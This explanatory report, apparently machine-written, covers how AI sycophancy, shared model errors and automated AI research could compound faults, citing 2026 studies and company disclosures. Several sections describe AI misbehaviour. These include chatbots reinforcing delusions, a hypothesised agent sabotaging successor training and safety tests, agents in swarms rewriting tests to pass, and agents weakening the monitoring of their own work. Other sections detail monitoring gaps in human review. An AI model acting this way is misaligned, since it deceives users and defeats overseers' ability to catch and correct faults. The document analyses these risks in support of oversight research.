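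The same influence can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced the typical size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

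Stable Diffusion, a real image generator, had a similar effect. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, people asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase. Nobody tested how long the effect lasted.

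Overseeing a modern model differs from these tasks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the feedback loop. A reviewer usually has more than half a second and can run tests, whereas nobody told the people judging faces which answers were right. A modern model is also trained on far more than one group's 5,000 answers. But unlike the network, it can give arguments for its answer. The network was trained to predict people's judgements, not to win their approval, so the experiment does not test whether training a model to win approval makes its errors more convincing. There is some evidence that people adopt language models' biases too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

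### Counting the same evidence twice

A loop of this kind might also make a whole population confident in the same false belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which many people and one AI try to estimate the same number. In each round, everyone makes a new, imprecise measurement, and the AI combines people's current beliefs and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, but it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

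Let λ₂ be the weight people give to the AI's stated confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value, and λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's. With N − 1 people, one extra unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ units to each person, and together they return

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units to the AI. This is the loop gain. At 1 or below, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above 1, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so the group becomes certain of a value it can no longer correct. With 100 people, the gain passes 1 as soon as both weights exceed 0.1.

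That threshold is low because the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the gain would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to give the AI more weight than its stated confidence warrants. The result shows only that the group never settles on exactly the right number, and its final estimate could still be close. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and AI abilities learned from sources other than people work against lock-in.

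They also simulated 100 people, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano, who debated four questions from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. On every question, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, simulated people's opinions can converge even when they don't influence one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance of simulated agents' opinions fell by 44% over ten rounds when they had no contact and by 70% to 86% when they were in groups, so much of the convergence came from the models playing them.

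Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models through an outside website. It covers 837,989 conversations with 167,062 people over a year. The researchers measured the diversity of concepts in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in diversity turned downward on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically clear.

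A new chatbot version could change what people write about without having learned their beliefs, for instance by being better at certain tasks. Messages can also become less varied without becoming less true. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat's users differ markedly from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so the pattern may not hold for chatbot users in general. Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as "partially supporting the hypothesis". The data support a fall in diversity after updates, but they do not show whether anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change.

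### How true facts can support a false belief

A false belief can also grow within one conversation. Sharma and colleagues found real conversations in which Claude confirmed users' delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how such confirmation could mislead even a perfectly rational user. The paper's simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and a false one, that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, and the more they believe a claim, the more often they voice it. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. If vaccines really were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.

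Suppose the user voices a worry about vaccines, and the chatbot never lies but picks the fact that best supports what the user said. It can report a worrying fact unless both facts are reassuring, so the chance of a worrying report is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% if it picked at random. The user assumes that it did pick at random and applies Bayes' rule:

odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

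The user's belief in the danger rises from 50% to 60%. The fact is true and the arithmetic is right, but the user is wrong about how the chatbot chose the fact. Someone who knew the chatbot's rule would instead multiply the odds by 0.84/0.64 = 1.31 and reach 57%.

The user is now more likely to voice the worry again, which brings more worrying facts. If the user's belief in the danger is b, the chance that the next fact is worrying is

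0.64b + 0.16(1 − b).

At b = 0.5, 40% of the facts the user hears are worrying, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once b exceeds about 0.71, the user hears mostly worrying facts, even though most facts are reassuring. Hearing just three more worrying facts than reassuring ones makes the user 77% sure of the falsehood. In a conversation with no time limit, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with under 1% of those talking to an impartial chatbot.

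Chandra and colleagues also vary how often the chatbot is sycophantic. With the same settings, a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood will keep hearing mostly support for it if more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. If the chatbot can also invent facts, the threshold falls to about 17%. Requiring truthfulness helps, but a truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to report. They cite a rough estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but that comes from medical and mathematical test questions, so it may not apply to long personal conversations.

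Warning users that a chatbot may be sycophantic has a similar limit, because they still don't know how often it is. A run of worrying facts about vaccines could come from a biased chatbot or from an honest one reporting real dangers, so a warned user cannot ignore it completely. In the simulations, warnings made delusional spirals much rarer, but the spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, users noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. A sycophantic chatbot that reported only true facts misled warned users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

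The remaining risk is small, however, for a user who starts undecided and accurately understands how such chatbots might behave. That user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. In their model, though, users who don't expect the chatbot to be selective face most of the risk.

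### Tests with real people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the effect of selected evidence on 557 people. Participants had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them three more numbers. Someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because they fit both the guess and the real rule.

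When the chatbot used a list of random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When it behaved as usual, only 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% who succeeded when it was told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic one. But only 14.1% found the rule when the chatbot chose numbers that contradicted their guess, so agreement was not the only obstacle. The task took about five minutes, too short to show a belief growing over weeks.

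In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together despite its sycophancy. It also made their answers to questions with a correct solution more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that this happened because users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as people can allow for a scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. Omitted facts are harder to allow for, because the user cannot reconstruct what the chatbot left out. But this chatbot still gave many arguments against the user's leaning, so it left out much less than it could have.

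In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations to test a theory by Dohnány et al. that users and chatbots amplify each other's beliefs. They analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other predicted the delusional messages better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

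The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence on it, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. The user's messages raised those odds by about 27%. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so its replies change as soon as the user's mind does, while a real chatbot may keep defending a belief that the user has begun to doubt. But many of the 19 people came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the fact that one message predicts another does not prove causation. Testing for causation by trying to induce delusions would be unethical.

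### Outside evidence and second opinions

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the user hears only from the chatbot. Adding other sources makes the user considerably less likely to stay stuck in a false belief. With the same settings and a truthful chatbot that is sycophantic in 60% of its replies, even a user who was nearly certain of a false belief would drift back towards the truth if about a third of the facts they heard came from impartial sources.

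In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) also add outside evidence to a model of this kind. The strength of their feedback, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. When there is no initial tilt towards either belief, a false belief can sustain itself once a exceeds 1. At a = 1.5, the user settles at about 84% confidence in the false belief, and steady outside evidence with a strength of 0.33 is enough to undo it. At a = 2.5, the evidence needs a strength of 1.63, about five times as much. If the chatbot selects its sources to suit the user, the evidence it cites strengthens the feedback instead. These strengths have no real-world units, and nobody has measured them.

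Neither model lets the chatbot learn from its users. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy adapts to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. This extension is closer to training on approval, but it is also theoretical.

People may not look for outside evidence when an AI's answer matches what they already think. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check surprising answers more than expected ones. In this model, the AI's best strategy is to tilt its answers towards users' existing beliefs, because users check those answers less. False beliefs can therefore weaken oversight, because a reviewer who shares the AI's mistake has little reason to check it.

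Asking a second model could help a user catch a false belief, but less so if the user tells both models the belief and both are sycophantic. Models may also make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With errors this correlated, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated. But the correlation overstates the models' shared bias, because some events surprise every forecaster. If all three models give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical even if 50% was a reasonable forecast.

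In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three or five AIs often changed their answers to match when the AIs agreed. Disagreement among the AIs made people rely less on the majority but did not necessarily make them more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI when its separate assessments agreed, but showing them that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions. A second opinion may therefore reinforce an error that both opinions share, while doing little to expose an error that appears in only one.

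Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but Spiro found no clear influence from AI after accounting for the crowd's movement towards the correct answers. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to AI.

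## Is the loop running inside AI companies?

Inside an AI company, AI agents do much of the work of building new models and much of the review, so an error can pass from one model to the next with far less human involvement than in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. If a review misses a fault in the training code or data, the next model may learn from it and then help build its own successor.

An ordinary bug could be enough to start the loop. Chandna and colleagues found that faulty training code had taught Wen and colleagues' model to argue for answers it could not work out. If a company's agents wrote a bug like that and its reviewers missed it, the next model might be better at arguing for answers than at working them out. The company would then use that model to write and review code.

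Pistillo and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a more alarming version, the "misalignment cycle". It begins when a company unknowingly gives research work to a misaligned agent. The agent could slow down alignment research, corrupt the data used to train its successor's reward model, or sabotage the tests that would reveal the successor's misalignment. The company would then give the same kind of work to the successor, which would be more capable of interfering in these ways.

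The misalignment cycle is a hypothesis, and Pistillo and colleagues describe each step as something that could happen. In the real incidents they cite, agents tried to hack government websites and other companies, but none altered a successor. There is better evidence for the conditions that would make such a cycle possible. Pistillo and colleagues call these conditions handoff, meaning that people transfer research work, its review and decisions about it to AI agents.

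### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. According to The Decoder, the share was over 80% in mid-2026 and in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so checking every line would have meant reading about eight times as much. These figures do not measure how much of the code anyone checked or how much it advanced research.

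Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also rates how much of the company's AI research AI performs. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. In more than 90% of the work, agents did at least large parts of the task under close human direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

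A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated the 26%. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and could have overstated or understated it. The steep rise also depends on where the threshold for "leading" was set. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all the work above it.

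*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded partly by building tools that make the agents' work easier to follow. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, so fewer people may learn the skills that reviewers will need later.

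Human review takes up a larger share of a project's time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a project takes 80 days of work and 20 days of review. If agents do the work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and 20 of them are review. Halving the review would shorten the original project by 10% and the faster one by about 36%. Pistillo and colleagues use this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that competing companies will keep handing more of the process to agents. They quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company can therefore have a strong reason to cut review even if its staff trust the agents no more than before.

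### How much faster research has become

Faster research leaves the same number of reviewers with less time for each advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure the speedup. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

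The estimate uses an index of model capabilities that Anthropic adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

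METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from speeding up further over the next year.

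Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's public account had also sounded more certain than its private one. Its public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

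METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic said in a securities filing on 2 November that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

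METR's findings are good evidence of a feedback loop in capability, in which better models help build better models. The findings do not show that faults accumulate in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where people and automatic tests can detect faults most easily.

### Fifty transcripts out of fifty million

Anthropic monitors its agents before and after they act. In August 2026, one system checked more than a billion decisions before agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system examines transcripts of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. After further automatic filtering, about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers.

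Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that its monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use this rate to estimate the weekly total:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million

100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, human reviewers read about one in every 1 to 2 million transcripts, and one in every 2,000 of those the monitors flag. These figures cover only that platform. OpenAI's published figures imply that it escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 transcripts from its internal coding agents.

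Such a low reading rate does not by itself show that oversight is failing. Reading 50 million transcripts a week at five minutes each would take about 100,000 full-time reviewers. The count of 50 also covers only dedicated safety review. Employees see some of their agents' output during their own work, and would not normally report it as a safety review.

People can also sometimes check work without reading it. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading everything the agents wrote would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody had to, because a computer could check the final proof. But no such check exists for whether a safety test measures the right thing or whether a dataset will teach a model bad habits.

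Where there is no automatic check, human review depends on which transcripts the monitors select. Suppose 10 of each week's 50 million transcripts contain a serious fault. If people read 50 chosen at random each week, they would see a faulty one about once every 100,000 weeks. If they instead read the 50 that the monitors ranked most urgent, and those included nine of the ten faulty ones, they would see nine every week.

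The monitors can only select faults they can detect. Reading some transcripts at random would help, but 50 a week are too few to rule out rare faults. If people read 50 a week for a year and found no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, at 95% confidence, or about 58,000 faulty transcripts a week.

Human reviewers catch a fault only if a monitor flags it, the flagged case reaches a person, and that person recognises the fault. If these steps succeeded 90%, 50% and 80% of the time, people would catch only 36% of faults. Apollo Research has tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors by planting faults in agents' transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review or of the AI summaries used before it.

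Reviewers also need time to stop a fault after they find it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A sudden influx of 5,000 serious flags could take almost two years to handle at the usual 50 a week, although people would presumably work faster in an emergency. OpenAI has also reported agents weakening the monitoring of their own work, so reviewers cannot assume that every monitor is running as intended.

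### Can AI reviewers replace people?

Automated review can cover far more records than people could read. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It found four, all built by the same outside partner. The search shows that companies can find extremely rare incidents when they know what to look for, but not how many incidents it missed.

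In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations immediately after each reply. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assessments will improve as the models do, because each model assesses its own conversations.

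This was meant to detect harmful requests from users, and it works better for that than for detecting faults in the model itself. A model with bad judgement about its own work might bring the same bad judgement to the review. The 78% figure measures agreement with another AI, so it does not count harmful conversations that both missed. The tests of shared errors suggested that using a different model as the reviewer reduces this problem but does not remove it.

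AI agents can also help correct faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

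This result weakens the case for a misalignment cycle, because automation that could pass faults on can also remove them. However, the researchers had already identified the failures and could measure them, so an agent could try a method, see whether it worked and try another. An agent can't do this with a fault that nobody has noticed, because it has no score to improve. A larger commercial model might also respond differently to the same methods.

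### Judging what to work on

People at AI companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues consider handoff least advanced in this area, but they cite a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction.

A person who formally approves a decision may not have judged it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. The agent changed many decisions if that rate was 50%, but few if it was 80%.

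Models do not yet seem good enough at judging research to make these decisions alone. In *TASTE*, also published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on that many pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score could be partly luck.

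In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These samples are also small, but the results don't suggest that models have improved at judging research proposals as they have at coding and mathematics. The human score is also limited, since people matched the labels only 77% of the time and presumably disagree about some of the proposals. Still, it would be a mistake to replace human judgement with a model's based on these results, especially for research whose findings will take months to check.

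### How faults could spread

For the loop to run away, faults must pass from one model to the next faster than reviewers remove them. Suppose one fault would lead to x similar faults in the next model if nobody reviewed the work, and reviewers catch a share c of them before they reach it. The loop gain is then

g = x(1 − c).

If x is 5, faults die out over successive models when the catch rate is above 80% and multiply when it is below. For example, a catch rate of 90% gives a gain of 0.5, while 70% gives a gain of 1.5. Nobody has published an estimate of x for a real company, and c is also uncertain because tests of human reviewers are missing.

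Faults can also spread among agents that work together, without any retraining. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. In reward hacking, an agent gets credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

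Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer who accepts one cheat could therefore affect much more than that piece of work.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection because Vaid's agents could still learn from it after it was caught. The formula for g is therefore too optimistic, since it assumes that a fault stops spreading once a reviewer catches it. A company might do better to keep rejected work away from other agents. But these agents influenced one another by example, and the study does not show cheating passing into a successor. For that to happen, the cheating would also have to affect the successor's training data, its rewards or the tests used to select it.

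Companies test new models before releasing them, and engineers are likely to investigate a fault that lowers a model's scores but less likely to notice one that leaves them unchanged. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. They also quote a company's admission that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Both weaknesses could let a fault through, but neither is a known case of one model passing a fault to its successor.

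Automation may make such a case easier to find. When an agent writes training code, it usually leaves a detailed transcript of its work, which a human engineer rarely does. If a company finds a fault in a finished model, it can search those transcripts for the change that caused it, provided it kept them and the agent's monitoring was working at the time.

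## Could these effects add up to misalignment across society?

A fault that an AI company's reviewers miss can reach all of the company's users at once. People make huge numbers of mistakes without AI, but different people make different ones, and somebody often notices. Mistakes become systematic when many people rely on the same few models, the models err in the same direction, and decisions based on those errors remove later chances to correct them.

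### One error a thousand times

Suppose 1,000 people estimate the cost of a bridge, and each is typically off by 10%, some too high and some too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will typically be off by 10%/√1,000, or about 0.3%. If they all copy the estimate of one model that is also typically off by 10%, the average will typically be off by 10%.

Errors cancel like this only when people combine their judgements, as they do in averages, votes and market prices. Security holes never cancel out, but an attacker who finds one hole that was copied into 1,000 programs can get into all of them, instead of having to find 1,000 different holes one by one.

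Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for how many independent opinions N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two opinions' errors. The researchers had copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.70. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula gives the same figure for 1,000 copies, though the largest group they tested had 40. Between small models from different companies, the correlation was 0.40, which would make 1,000 opinions equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

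Training on preferences made the errors more alike. In one model with 70 billion parameters, it raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, even as accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Training can therefore improve accuracy while making the remaining mistakes more widely shared. However, the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

People's forecasts are not fully independent either. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At those levels, 1,000 people would be worth only about 3 to 10 independent forecasters. Replacing them with copies of one model would lose much of that diversity, but far fewer than 999 independent opinions.

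Models may also have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro compared the biases of the models and the Metaculus forecasters across five subjects, such as technology and geopolitics. Their patterns of bias were similar before ChatGPT's launch (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). The patterns should have grown more alike if forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, but five subjects are too few for a firm conclusion.

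*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree too much depends on what one compares them with, because many models fail the same hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones wrong. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.375 across the test. Difficulty alone could therefore explain a figure like the 0.40 between different companies' models. The errors still wouldn't cancel out, but replacing the models with people might not help if people find the same questions hard.

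Shared errors can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would reveal them. Suppose each of ten employers rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will reject about one good applicant in ten million. If they all use the same model, all ten will reject one in five. Those applicants never get a job in which they could prove the model wrong, so the employers' records contain no sign of the mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

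A single fix can correct a shared error everywhere, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but somebody has to notice the error first.

### Institutions that need people less

Institutions could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep institutions responsive explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind may matter more but is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

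Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from companies that need their work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers by default, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

A government funded by taxes on AI companies would likewise depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to the public. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined their followers usually died out with them. But ideas that AI systems create and pass on could survive without thriving human followers.

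The paper's clearest real example is cultural. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The behaviour had spread from one model to others without any rater approving it. The harm was small, though, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it. Deliberately shifting public opinion through an everyday chatbot may also be difficult, since an experiment by Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect.

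Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it just when it stops needing them.

The earlier parts of the loop concern people's ability to judge what AI does. Here, people might judge it well but have lost the leverage to act on their judgement. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two problems could combine. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, even though they express their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people value. However,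 severe risks of this kind were rare in the Claude conversations the researchers studied.

The argument rests mainly on incentives and historical comparisons. Nobody has measured an institution becoming less responsive because AI replaced the people in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence alone does not meet that definition. A city, for example, depends on its waterworks but can still replace the managers.

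### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model why companies might let AI work go unchecked. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow. The cost of having a person check it depends on

wage × time until the result is clear / expertise of the checker.

A person can judge a picture in seconds, but the results of an investment plan may take ten years to become clear. Companies will still automate investment planning if they expect to gain more than they themselves would lose from its failures.

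The model multiplies the amount of work agents do by the share nobody verifies and the share that is misaligned. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, people can check 600 of them, and 5% of the unchecked tasks go against what people intended. That leaves 20 undetected failures. If the agents do 10,000 tasks and people can still check only 600, there are 470 undetected failures, more than 20 times as many for 10 times the work.

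The supply of expert checkers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues assume that expertise, S, changes at the rate

dS/dt = aE^γ(W + σV)^(1 − γ) − λS.

E is time spent in education, W is practice through real work, V is practice in simulations, and σ is how realistic the simulations are. The speed of learning is a, the speed of forgetting is λ, and the importance of education relative to practice is γ. With γ at 0.5 and no simulations, losing three-quarters of practical work eventually halves expertise, which doubles the cost of checking. If simulations half as useful as real work replaced the lost hours, expertise would settle at 79% of its original level.

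Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which companies automate the routine work through which juniors become experts. Today's experts speed up this process because their corrections become training data that helps automate their own jobs.

The best-measured step is the loss of junior jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced human tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly supported people's judgement. A shortage of junior jobs now does not prove a shortage of experts in twenty years. Shen and Tamkin's short experiment with programmers makes that later shortage plausible but cannot confirm it.

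Catalini and colleagues assume other steps in their model. One is that alignment erodes in proportion to the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify. Another is that using AI to check AI makes the erosion much worse because the two share blind spots. The studies of correlated errors give some support for shared blind spots. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers caught many bugs that people had missed, so replacing a human check with an AI one need not make oversight worse. Catalini and colleagues also acknowledge that tools that make agents' work easier to inspect could lower the cost of human checking.

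### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raised a detailed objection to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it. It also argues that these scenarios present technology as driving history while people look on.

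In Jedlička's account, people react to what they believe AI will do, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Beliefs about AI can also lead people to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

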